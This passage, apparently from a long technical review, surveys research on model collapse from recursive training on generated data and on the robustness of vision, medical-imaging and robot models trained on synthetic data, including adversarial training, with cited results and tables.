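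They expect average performance to hold up as data accumulates, but expect models to lose some rare data, at an unknown rate. In a model like the snow example, the expected number of rounds until only one kind of item remains is proportional to the number of examples multiplied by the entropy of the original data. They calculate that with the amount of text now available, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

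This calculation gives little indication of how soon a particular rare case will disappear. A case expected to occur once on average in a dataset has about a 37% chance of being absent, whether the dataset contains a hundred examples or a trillion. A larger dataset is less likely to miss a case of a given frequency, but there are always rarer cases that it could still miss.

### Checking outputs and ignoring easy words

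Developers can also check generated data before reusing it. Sumit and colleagues summarise the evidence, which is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that verification can prevent collapse, but Yi and colleagues found that the early gains level off or reverse unless the checker is perfectly reliable. Fu and colleagues proved that keeping the examples a model is most confident about prevents collapse in the setting they analysed. Qiao and colleagues showed that selection can speed up collapse if the selected data is biased. A confidence filter could easily introduce such a bias, because a model is often less sure about rare cases.

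Other researchers have changed the training objective. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, September 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in which a method called truncated cross-entropy let models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. The study is almost certainly the one in the preprint *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), which reports the same method and figure.

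Truncated cross-entropy ignores words that the model already predicts with high confidence. If p is the probability it gives to the correct next word and γ is a threshold such as 0.9, then:

loss = −ln p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ

The rule relies on models being especially confident about text they wrote themselves. It reduces the influence of that text, leaving more room for less predictable material. The researchers tested it over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the existing training data, and the team added a fixed amount of new human text. The human share fell from 100% to about 15%. They tracked performance on grammar, common sense, mathematics and recall of facts from the training text. The 2.3-fold figure is a delay in collapse under these conditions, not evidence that the method prevents it.

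### How little real data is enough

Several recent theoretical results concern how much outside data is needed to prevent collapse. The most widely publicised is by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), whose paper *Lost in Retraining* appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026. They studied exponential families, a class of relatively simple statistical models that includes the Gaussian. If a model repeatedly learns by maximum likelihood from its own output alone, certain averages of the data drift at random until they reach a state they cannot leave. For example, the share of examples with snow could reach 0% or 100% and stay there.

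Jangjoo and colleagues showed that a single outside example in each round can prevent this, however many generated examples accompany it. If the model's estimate of snow falls to zero, an outside example can raise it again. A prior (a built-in preference for some parameter values) can also help, but it did not prevent collapse in one of their examples. King's College London said in a press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". But according to the paper, the effect depends on the model, the prior and the source of the outside data.

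One example per round is also far too little for accuracy. In one of their examples, the model estimates the average of a Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of pedestrians in a picture. With m outside examples per round and a true average of μ, the estimate never settles but keeps fluctuating:

typical fluctuation ÷ true average = 1 ÷ √(2mμ)

If the true average is 1, using a single outside example per round leaves a typical error of 71%. Reducing the error to 7% takes 100 outside examples per round. Adding more generated examples slows the fluctuations but does not reduce the error.

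*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, NeurIPS 2025) analyses training in which each round adds model output to the existing data but no new real data. After T rounds, only about 1/T of the training data is real. The paper proves that, for sufficiently smooth models, the error stays below a limit proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples added per round. The limit does not grow with T, although n must increase slowly with T.

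Accumulating data fails to prevent collapse for some specially constructed models. In one case, the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even though all the original data remains in the training set. These models are artificial, but they disprove the claim that accumulation always prevents collapse.

On the real web, new human text arrives mixed with unlabelled machine text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied this case for a Gaussian. The estimates converge to the true values if, and only if, this sum grows without limit:

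Σ (real share of each new batch × that batch's share of all data so far)

With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks roughly as 1/t. A constant real share of 1% is therefore enough, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, but a share that falls as 1/√t is not.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. When less than half of each batch is generated, the average squared error in the mean falls as fast as it would with real data alone, up to a constant factor, so doubling the number of rounds roughly halves it. When 90% is generated, the update rule implies that halving the error requires multiplying the number of rounds by about 32.

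Knowing which examples are real can be valuable even when there is no collapse. *Model Non-Collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2026) compares the best error guarantees with and without this knowledge, for data that falls into distinct categories. Even when fresh real data prevents collapse, the ratio between the two guarantees can grow without bound as batches get larger.

### Models that train on each other's output

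The web contains output from many models, so a new model may learn from text by competing models as well as its own. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) gave two copies of a small Llama model different private data, with science questions for one and school mathematics for the other. Both copies also trained on the same collection of books. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers fine-tuned each copy on a mixture of its original data and text that both copies had generated.

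When half the data was generated, the science model's loss on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and its loss on science hardly changed. Without any generated data, its loss on mathematics rose to 2.5. The science model had gained knowledge, through the generated text, from data it never saw. When all the data was generated, the mathematics model's loss on mathematics rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

The two copies also became more alike when half of their training data was model-generated. The similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 is the maximum, but fell to 0.70 without generated data. Models that resemble each other may also fail on the same inputs, which would make a second model less useful as a check.

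*Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) reports that adding models can make collapse worse, unless the added models are trained on human data and then kept fixed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its theory, a model collapses if data can reach it, directly or through other models, from a model that lacks a stable source. A model that trains only on another model's output can avoid collapse if the other model has stable sources.

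### From lost cases to brittleness

Collapse can make a model brittle without noticeably affecting its ordinary test score. Suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate on every kind of picture, and a version trained on repeatedly generated data has a 50% error rate on snow but still 5% on everything else. Their overall error rates depend on how common snow is:

| Share of snow pictures | Error of original classifier | Error after losing snow |
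|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5.45% |
| 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 5% | 18.5% |

On an ordinary test where 1% of pictures show snow, the two classifiers' error rates differ by less than half a percentage point, which could easily be mistaken for noise. In a snowy region where 30% of pictures show snow, the second classifier makes almost four times as many errors as the first. These numbers are invented, and a classifier might recognise snow from earlier training even if its latest training data contains none.

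Even measuring the rare class's share of the output may not reveal the damage. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained an image generator on small pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generator's output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise added to the recycled data can cause this by pushing other pictures into the bag category while scattering the real bags.

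*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes a similar danger in medicine. As models trained on AI-written medical records that nobody had checked, rare but critical findings such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) disappeared from the content they generated. The rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%. A hospital that sees many patients with these conditions would be at greater risk than the average suggests, though this is an inference that the study is not known to have tested.

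Few experiments on model collapse test shifted inputs, meaning inputs that differ from the training distribution. Shumailov and colleagues tested only on the original WikiText-2 test set. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues used several benchmarks but did not compare ordinary and shifted versions of the same task. Vu and colleagues tested each model on the other's subject, but that subject was already familiar because the generated training data included answers to questions about it.

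Sumit and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to trivia and search questions and tested it on multiple-choice exam questions from a different source. Over five rounds, overall accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but accuracy among the fifth of answers in which the model was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. The experiment cannot show whether the change of source made the decline worse, because it did not include a matching test on questions like those in training.

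The most direct evidence comes from repeated training on checked answers. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, found that accuracy on standard tests rose while the diversity of solutions and out-of-distribution performance declined. Out-of-distribution performance did not decline in every case, however. When they trained models on school mathematics and tested them on harder algebra, repeated fine-tuning on correct answers reduced performance, but repeated training on pairs of correct and incorrect answers improved it.

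None of these experiments reports effective robustness, and the theorems on avoiding collapse do not address it. At best, the theorems guarantee that a model ends up close to one trained on the original data. If the original pictures were all taken in daylight, a model can avoid collapse completely and still fail on pictures taken at night.

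## Experiments with models trained on generated images

Researchers have trained models on generated images instead of photographs and tested their robustness on shifted real images. The results depend heavily on the type of shift. Compared with models trained on photographs, these models have done much worse on blurred or noisy pictures, about as well on objects in unusual places, and sometimes better on drawings.

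### The first broad benchmark

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, compared four models that other teams had trained on generated pictures, mostly from Stable Diffusion, with nine models trained on real pictures. Two of the four, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, are ordinary classifiers trained on pictures labelled with the class named in the prompt. The third, SynCLR, learned without class labels from groups of pictures that share a caption, but Singh and colleagues then trained its final layer on real ImageNet photographs. The fourth is a version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with the class names.

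Each cell in the table gives the real-data model first and the generated-data model second. For SynCLR, the real-data model is MoCo v3, which also learns without class labels.

| Test | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | MoCo v3 / SynCLR | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images (millions) | 1.2 / 1.2 | 1.2 / 16 | 1.2 / 600 | 400 / 371 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 80% / 43% | 77% / 51% | 77% / 80% | 68% / 55% |
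| Share of accuracy kept under corruption | 66% / 34% | 70% / 50% | 71% / 62% | 67% / 43% |
| Share kept under attack | 34% / 5% | 36% / 17% | 17% / 9% | 13% / 4% |
| Share kept in unusual contexts | 39% / 44% | 50% / 50% | 45% / 58% | 63% / 54% |
| Points lost when the background misleads | 5.7 / 8.5 | 7.9 / 5.4 | 9.5 / 6.2 | 5.9 / 5.3 |
| Recognising unfamiliar inputs (AUROC) | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.72 |

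The corruption figures average ten kinds of damage, including noise, motion blur, snow, poor focus and heavy compression. In the attack, someone who knows the model's parameters changes each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. On both tests, the model trained on generated data kept a smaller share of its accuracy in all four pairs. However, training on real photographs does not guarantee robustness. MAE, another model trained on real ImageNet pictures, kept only 51% of its accuracy under corruption and 1% under attack, so the training method matters too.

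The other tests gave mixed results. An unusual context might be an aeroplane in a forest, and the table compares pictures that have two unusual attributes with pictures that have none. The background test pastes a cut-out object onto a scene from another class, and three of the four generated-data models lost fewer points on it than their real-data counterparts. Singh and colleagues conclude that the supervised ViT-B does worse than its real-data counterparts on everything except shape bias, but in their tables it does slightly better than the real-data ViT-B on backgrounds and on the more unusual contexts.

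Models trained on generated images were mostly well calibrated on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and to some extent on ImageNet-R, a collection of art, cartoons and other renditions. They were much less well calibrated on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Models trained on real images were also poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, though generally less so.

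### Comparing models with equal ordinary accuracy

Most of these pairs are poorly matched. The ViT-B trained on generated images had 13 times as many training images as its counterpart but was still 26 points less accurate on ordinary photographs, which may explain part of its apparent lack of robustness.

A second set of CLIP models allows a better comparison. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) took captions from a large web collection. They trained some models on the original pictures, some on pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions, and some on both, picking one of the two at random each time a caption was used. Singh and colleagues tested these models for robustness. The corruption figures below cover only five of the ten kinds of damage.

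| Pictures | Captions (millions) | Ordinary accuracy | Kept under corruption | Kept under attack | Kept in unusual contexts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 64 | 55% | 44% | 9% | 52% | 0.22 |
| Generated | 371 | 55% | 31% | 4% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Real | 371 | 66% | 52% | 12% | 61% | 0.14 |
| Both | 371 | 66% | 52% | 12% | 61% | 0.11 |

The models in the first two rows are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the one trained on generated images gets only about 17% of corrupted images right, against 24% for the other. Low ordinary accuracy therefore cannot explain its weakness under corruption. The generated-data model also had almost six times as many captions, which would be expected to help. Some training settings differed between the two sizes, so the comparison is imperfect. The two models perform about equally well in unusual contexts, and the generated-data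 model is better calibrated.

The second and third rows are nearly a matched comparison, since the captions, model design and training settings are the same. Replacing the real pictures with generated ones lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points and removed a large part of the robustness to corruption. The model trained on both kinds of picture showed neither loss, but it had two pictures for each caption. Its result therefore shows that adding generated pictures did no harm, and is weaker evidence about the effect of replacing half of the real ones.

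### Missing noise and blur

Singh and colleagues suggest that models trained on generated images handle corrupted images poorly because their training images are usually clean. Real photographs already contain some sensor noise, blur and compression damage, so a model trained on them learns to cope with it. The team did not test this explanation by adding noise to the generated training images, but its comparison of prompts indirectly supports it.

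In that comparison, ViT-B classifiers trained on 16 million generated images kept 42% of their accuracy under corruption when the prompts were bare class names, 44% when the prompts also included captions of real photographs, and 54% when the prompts used 80 standard templates. The templates, which the makers of CLIP wrote, include "a blurry photo of a" and "a pixelated photo of a". Higher ordinary accuracy does not explain the templates' advantage, because the caption-trained model had the highest of the three (60%, against 55% for the templates). The templates also include prompts for drawings, toys and sculptures, and this variety may also have helped.

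Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, found that training sets that include generated pictures can produce very robust classifiers. They combined the generated pictures with style transfer, which redraws a picture with the colours and textures of another, and with standard distortions. Their classifiers reached 93.54% accuracy on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a record for that test at the time. Style transfer lowered the quality of the generated pictures by a common measure but made them more useful for training.

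Missing noise is a less convincing explanation for the weakness under attack, because the choice of prompt changed the share of accuracy kept under attack by only about a percentage point in the experiment with 16 million pictures. The shape-bias test uses pictures in which an object's outline suggests one class and its surface texture another. Models trained on generated pictures tended to rely on the outline more than models trained on real ones. This is puzzling because earlier work had found that shape bias makes models more robust to corruption, whereas here the models with more shape bias were less robust. Singh and colleagues suggest that generated pictures may vary enough in shape but too little in texture, which would largely force a model to rely on shape.

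### Sketches, art and the wording of prompts

Other experiments find that generated images improve robustness, which seems to contradict the benchmark. These experiments differ from the benchmark in the distribution shift they test, the prompts, the baseline and the generator, and each of these differences can reverse a result.

Fan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on up to 64 million generated pictures. With a million training pictures from each source, accuracy on four shifted tests was as follows:

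| Training pictures | ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | ImageNet-R (renditions) | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 66.7% | 15.6% | 40.3% | 29.4% |
| Generated from captions | 45.3% | 7.2% | 35.7% | 19.5% |
| Generated from 80 templates | 40.4% | 5.1% | 52.9% | 33.5% |

Training on template pictures made models more robust than training on photographs did when they were tested on renditions and sketches, but less robust when they were tested on new photographs, so testing on only one of these kinds of image would be misleading. More data did not remove the difference. With 64 million template pictures, accuracy rose to 69.3% on renditions but only to 49.6% on new photographs, compared with 68.8% on new photographs for a model trained on 1.3 million real pictures.

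Much of the advantage on art probably comes from the templates, some of which ask for sketches and renditions. The art tests therefore differ less from the generated-data model's training images than from the other model's. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (Bansal and Grover, 2023) measured this with a standard distance between sets of pictures. Its generated pictures, made from the same 80 templates, were closer than ImageNet photographs to both art tests, and further from two tests made of photographs.

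They also added generated images to 100 ImageNet classes and varied the prompts. Accuracy on sketches was 28.6% with photographs alone, 35.7% when every prompt was "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and 48.4% with all 80 prompt templates. Generated images can therefore improve accuracy on sketches even when no prompt asks for a sketch, though they help much more when some prompts do.

Another setting, called guidance, controls how strictly the generator follows its prompt. Stricter guidance makes objects easier to recognise but the pictures less varied. When Fan and colleagues used only class names as prompts and a common guidance value of 7.5, a model trained on a million generated pictures reached 22.5% accuracy on renditions. Lowering the value to 2 raised this to 41.0%, about the same as training on real photographs. Some classes remained a problem at any setting because the generators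 drew the wrong thing. Several generators had trouble with tiger cats and vine snakes, among others.

### Adding to photographs or replacing them

Bansal and Grover trained classifiers on 1.3 million real pictures, on the same number generated by Stable Diffusion, or on both sets together. For ResNeXt-50, one of the five designs they tried, accuracy on sketches was 25.0% with real pictures, 21.6% with generated ones and 40.1% with both. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from odd angles and in odd places, the corresponding accuracies were 40.6%, 19.4% and 39.4%. Adding generated pictures greatly improved accuracy on sketches and made little difference on photographs, while replacing the real pictures reduced accuracy on every test.

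However, Bansal and Grover's effective-robustness figures are higher for the classifiers trained only on generated pictures, which average 35.6 points, than for those trained on both sets, which average 8.6. The first figure is not meaningful, because Bansal and Grover fitted a straight line to ordinary ImageNet classifiers and extended it to models with less than half their accuracy. On ObjectNet the figure is 49.9 points, although ResNeXt-50 got only 19.4% of those pictures right, so the line must have predicted an accuracy of roughly −30%. The figure for the combined set is more reliable, because those classifiers were about as accurate on ordinary pictures as the ones used to fit the line.

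The generated pictures seem to have helped by bringing in material from the web that ImageNet lacks. Pictures from a generator that had learned only from ImageNet did not improve accuracy on sketches. When the team trained Stable Diffusion further on ImageNet, its pictures became closer to the real training data but less useful under distribution shift, raising accuracy on sketches to only 28.2%, compared with 40.1% without the further training. DeepAugment, a purpose-built method of distorting real photographs, achieved much of the same gain, with 45.2% on sketches in the 100-class experiment against 48.4% for Stable Diffusion.

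If the benefit comes from the generator's own training data, a developer might do better using that data directly. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, tested this with a version of Stable Diffusion whose training pictures were public. For each of five recognition tasks, they trained a CLIP model further on relevant pictures that were either generated or retrieved from the original collection. The retrieved pictures matched or beat the generated ones on every task. Accuracy at naming aircraft models rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 generated pictures and to 82.7% with the same number of retrieved ones. It took 500,000 generated pictures to match 15,000 retrieved ones, and adding generated pictures to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

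Geng and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy and left robustness to later work. Their result still affects how to interpret the sketch experiments, because neither Fan and colleagues nor Bansal and Grover included a model trained on sketches retrieved from the web. Such a model might well do better than one trained on generated sketches. Many developers cannot train on retrieved images, though, because the companies behind most generators do not release the training pictures.

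### Newer generators and their artefacts

Geng and colleagues also investigated why generated pictures were worse training data. A generator leaves artefacts, such as smeared edges or unnatural textures, and it also gets content wrong, for example by giving an airliner too many engines. To separate the two effects, the team added noise to the retrieved photographs and used Stable Diffusion to remove it, which introduces the generator's artefacts but keeps most of the content. Even the weakest treatment lowered accuracy for aircraft, while accuracy for the broader ImageNet classes hardly fell until the treatment was fairly strong. Photographs treated at half strength were still better training data than fully generated pictures, so both artefacts and wrong content lowered accuracy.

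One might expect better generators to solve these problems. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, found the opposite for simple prompts. They used thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025 to draw 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, giving only the class name as a prompt, and trained a ResNet-50 on each set:

| Source of training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures from the same source | Accuracy on real photographs |
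|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 97.9% | 9.9% |

The test photographs were ordinary, but they are a distribution shift for a model that has seen only generated pictures. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures is extremely brittle under this shift. Models trained to locate or outline objects showed the same downward trend.

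Odunlami and colleagues' results suggest that a test on generated pictures can help a developer choose between architectures. The same test would be a poor way to choose between generators, because the generator with the best score on its own pictures in this table has the worst score on real ones.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues found faults in the pictures' fine detail and texture. Converting the pictures to depth maps, which keep only shape, made these faults less harmful. Part of the damage comes from the autoencoder, which compresses pictures and then rebuilds them. Training on real photographs that had been passed through an autoencoder lowered accuracy from 73.0% to about 70%. The drop to 45.5% or 9.9% is much larger, so the autoencoder cannot be the main cause.

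Poor coverage probably matters more. Given only a class name, newer generators tend to draw one clear object in the centre of a plain or blurred background, and their pictures cover less of the range of real photographs. Prompting with detailed descriptions of real photographs improved coverage and accuracy, especially for the generators that had done worst, but hardly improved textures. A newer generator may follow its prompt so closely that it adds little variety, in which case the developer has to supply the variety in the prompts. A developer who has no real photographs cannot base prompts on them.

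Artefacts are also hard to remove. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers to identify which generator had made a picture. A classifier trained on pictures from one set of prompts still scored 98.94% on pictures from very different prompts. Others stayed well above chance even when the researchers shrank every picture to two by two pixels. Fine texture doesn't survive at that size, so a generator's signature must also include broad features, such as colour and layout, that a developer cannot remove by blurring.

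### The share of generated pictures

Most of these studies compare training sets that are all real, all generated or an even mixture. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested five proportions of generated images. They had 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage and wanted a detector that could also recognise camouflaged ones. They used two current image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, to add foliage, netting or patterned covers to the photographs, producing 1,080 edited pictures. As a crude alternative, they drew black bars across the photographs.

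The table gives mean average precision on 303 real pictures of camouflaged vehicles, averaged over three training runs:

| Share of edited pictures | Qwen | Flux | Black bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| 25% | 69.9 | 61.4 | 62.6 |
| 50% | 61.5 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| 75% | 63.8 | 48.6 | 57.8 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 30.0 | 54.7 |

Training with a 25% share of edited pictures gave the best results with both generators and did not reduce performance on vehicles without camouflage, where the original detector scored 86.6. Larger shares generally gave worse results. The team changed the share by repeating the 360 photographs, so at the 25% setting each photograph appeared in training nine times as often as each edited picture, and three quarters of the distinct pictures were edited. This differs from generating one picture for every three photographs.

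The detector trained only on Flux images had a relative robustness of more than 100%, but only because it scored poorly on both tasks, with 28.4 on vehicles without camouflage and 30.0 on camouflaged ones.

Stein and colleagues think the detectors trained only on generated pictures learned to rely on artefacts that real pictures lack. The Flux edits looked sharper than the photographs around them, so the team tried blurring them and, separately, passing them through a second generator. Neither gave a consistent improvement, so sharpness was not the main reason the Flux pictures were worse. Removing the roughly 10% of pictures with visible faults did not help consistently either. The team noticed that Flux often followed the instructions less well and that Qwen kept the shape of the vehicle better.

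Artefacts are also unlikely to explain the whole decline at high shares. Scores also fell with black bars, which contain no generator artefacts, and at 100% the bars gave scores as high as Qwen's realistic camouflage did. Some of the loss presumably comes from training without any unobstructed vehicles.

The benefit also depended on how well the generators could already depict the subject. They produced unconvincing images of multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised covering rare in ordinary picture collections. Adding a 25% share of edited pictures lowered the score on real examples of it from 75.4 to 70.9 with Qwen and to 66.5 with Flux. After the team trained Qwen further on 14 pairs of pictures with and without this covering, the score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when half the training pictures were edited. The larger share somewhat reduced accuracy on foliage and netting. There were only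 69 test pictures of this type, and scores varied by several points between runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

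## Experiments that generate data to widen coverage

Many of the generated pictures in the experiments above covered a narrower range than photographs do. But developers can also use a generator to add lighting, diseases, attacks or backgrounds that their collected data lacks. Researchers have tried this with simulators, adversarial training and edited photographs, and each approach has raised robustness to some shifts.

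### Brain scans with impossible contrasts

Most simulators are designed to imitate reality as closely as possible. In randomised simulation, also called domain randomisation, the developer instead varies lighting, texture, contrast or physics well beyond realistic limits, hoping that real conditions will fall within the range the model has learned to handle.

SynthSeg, which Billot and colleagues published in 2023, applies this idea to segmentation, the task of labelling every point in a brain scan with the structure it belongs to. The task is hard because the same tissue can look bright under one magnetic resonance setting and dark under another. Roberts, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection*, build on SynthSeg's procedure, which turns a 3D map of labelled structures into an artificial scan:

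1. Bend, rotate and flip the map at random.
2. For each structure, draw an average brightness between 25 and 225 and a spread between 5 and 25.
3. Give each point a brightness of (average + spread × random number) × eᵇ, where b varies smoothly across the scan and imitates uneven scanner sensitivity.
4. Blur the scan to a random resolution and add noise.

In the generated scans, every structure has the same range of possible brightness, and as a result many scans have contrasts that no scanner would produce. A network trained on them cannot rely on white matter being bright, so it has to use shape and position.

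However, a map of a healthy brain contains no strokes or tumours, so Roberts and colleagues use PathoDraw, a program that draws artificial lesions into the maps before step 2. It draws lesions along the white-matter tracts, lesions in areas that share a blood supply, and compact lesions anywhere in the brain. Some push the surrounding tissue aside, as a growing tumour does. The program renders each brain with and without its lesion under the same settings, so the difference between the two scans shows exactly what the network should find. The maps came from 1,033 healthy young adults, but the network never trained on a real scan or lesion.

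The team tested it on real scans from 37 sites. The Dice score measures how well a predicted lesion matches the one an expert outlined:

Dice = 2 × overlap ÷ (predicted volume + true volume)

The control in the table is the same network trained without artificial lesions. T1, T2 and FLAIR are types of scan.

| Condition and scan type | With artificial lesions | Control | Best published detector |
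|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, T1 | 0.369 | 0.184 | 0.386 |
| Brain tumour, T1 | 0.537 | 0.228 | 0.437 |
| Brain tumour, T2 | 0.657 | 0.462 | 0.646 |
| Brain tumour, FLAIR | 0.622 | 0.494 | none tested |
| White-matter lesions, T1 | 0.229 | 0.072 | 0.130 |
| White-matter lesions, FLAIR | 0.259 | 0.255 | none tested |
| Brain swelling (PRES), FLAIR | 0.225 | 0.205 | none tested |

The published detectors were trained on real scans of healthy people, with a separate model for each scan type. A single network trained on artificial scans performed about as well or better, so training on artificial scans did not make it more brittle than those detectors. Roberts and colleagues did not compare it with detectors trained on real lesions, which might do even better.

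Artificial lesions more than doubled the score for tumours on T1 scans but hardly changed it for white-matter lesions on FLAIR scans. White-matter lesions are usually bright on FLAIR, so the control could probably find them by brightness alone. The control also used a different rule to turn its output into a lesion map, which may account for part of the differences in score.

The PRES scans are the closest to everyday hospital use. They came from 43 patients in a hospital archive, in 6 mm slices, and the network did poorly on them. All the scores are somewhat optimistic, because the benchmark uses the detection threshold that gives the best result on each test set, and a hospital would have to choose its threshold without knowing the answers.

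### Varied scenes for robots

Robot developers can vary scenes with a video generator as well as a physics simulator. In *RoboCurate*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) generated videos of a robot handling objects and used a second model to infer the movements in each video. To widen coverage, they changed the table, the object, the lighting and the background. They then replayed the inferred movements in a physics simulator and discarded videos that did not match the replay.

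They pretrained a robot-control model on about 3,000 real recordings, with or without 10,000 generated examples, and then trained it further on demonstrations of each test task. The table gives success rates on two sets of simulated tasks:

| Pretraining data | GR-1 Tabletop, 300 demonstrations per task | GR-1 Tabletop, 1,000 demonstrations per task | DexMimicGen, 100 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
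| Real recordings only | 15.4% | 27.9% | 44.6% |
| Real plus generated videos | 19.5% | 32.1% | 46.4% |
| Real plus generated videos with varied scenes | 22.7% | 34.0% | 49.3% |
| The same after filtering | 29.3% | 34.6% | 57.6% |

Varied scenes added two to three points in each column. Filtering added more than that in the two columns with fewer demonstrations, so wrong movement labels were probably a bigger problem there than a lack of variety. In a hand-checked sample, the replay test caught 70.4% of the good videos with wrong movement labels. A language model that checked only whether the video looked physically plausible caught 3.7%.

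Kim and colleagues also tested two real robots on unfamiliar tasks. One had real demonstrations only of picking up and placing a can. After it was also trained on generated videos, its success rate rose from 16.7% to 43.8% with a cup and from 0% to 25% at pouring. The other robot's success rate at lifting an unfamiliar box rose from 6.3% (2 of 32 attempts) to 15.6% (5 of 32). These gains came from generating about 50 examples of each new task and picking the best of several candidate videos. The team did not vary the scenes in these tests, so the evidence for varied scenes comes only from simulation.

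### Adversarial training

Adversarial training widens coverage by attacking the model while it learns. The training objective is:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y)], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, y its label, f the model, θ its parameters and δ a change to the pixels. The inner maximum is the most damaging change the rules allow, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to withstand it. For small pictures ε is usually 8/255, so no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range. Software approximates the worst change in about ten small steps, each of which moves every pixel in the direction that increases the loss:

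new x = clip(x + α × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x))

The step size is α, and "clip" keeps the total change within ε. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the extra steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training because the model has to be right about every allowed variation of a picture. With too few examples, robustness on new pictures starts to fall while the training loss is still improving. In early work, more elaborate edits, such as blending two pictures, did no better than random flips and crops, probably because the edited pictures stayed too close to the originals.

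Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, showed that generated pictures can supply the missing examples. They used image generators trained only on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, drew a million pictures from each, and labeled them with an ordinary classifier. Without generated pictures, robust accuracy (the share of test pictures a model still gets right under attack) was 54.4%.

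| Source of added pictures | Share of test pictures matched | Distance from real pictures (FID) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry random pictures | 12.2% | 117.6 | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 33.8% | 26.4 | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 39.1% | 13.8 | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 48.3% | 2.6 | 58.2% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 49.1% | 3.2 | 60.7% |

The second column roughly measures coverage as the share of test pictures that were the closest match to at least one generated picture. Coverage ranks the generators in the same order as robust accuracy does, whereas FID, a standard measure of picture quality, puts StyleGAN2 ahead of DDPM. Five generators are too few to establish that coverage matters more than quality, and the top two differ by less than a percentage point in coverage.

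The blurry pictures came from fitting a simple bell-curve model to each class. They hardly look like anything, so it is surprising that they helped. Gowal and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible model does not need a perfect generator, as long as the generator has some chance of producing every kind of real picture, the labelling classifier is right about real pictures, and the generator does not produce pictures that fool that classifier. Models of realistic size still benefit from a better generator.

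Robust accuracy reached 66.1% with 100 million DDPM pictures and a larger network, slightly above the previous best of 65.9%, which used extra real photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% with 300 million generated pictures. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) then reached 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, using 50 million pictures, a different network design and much longer training.

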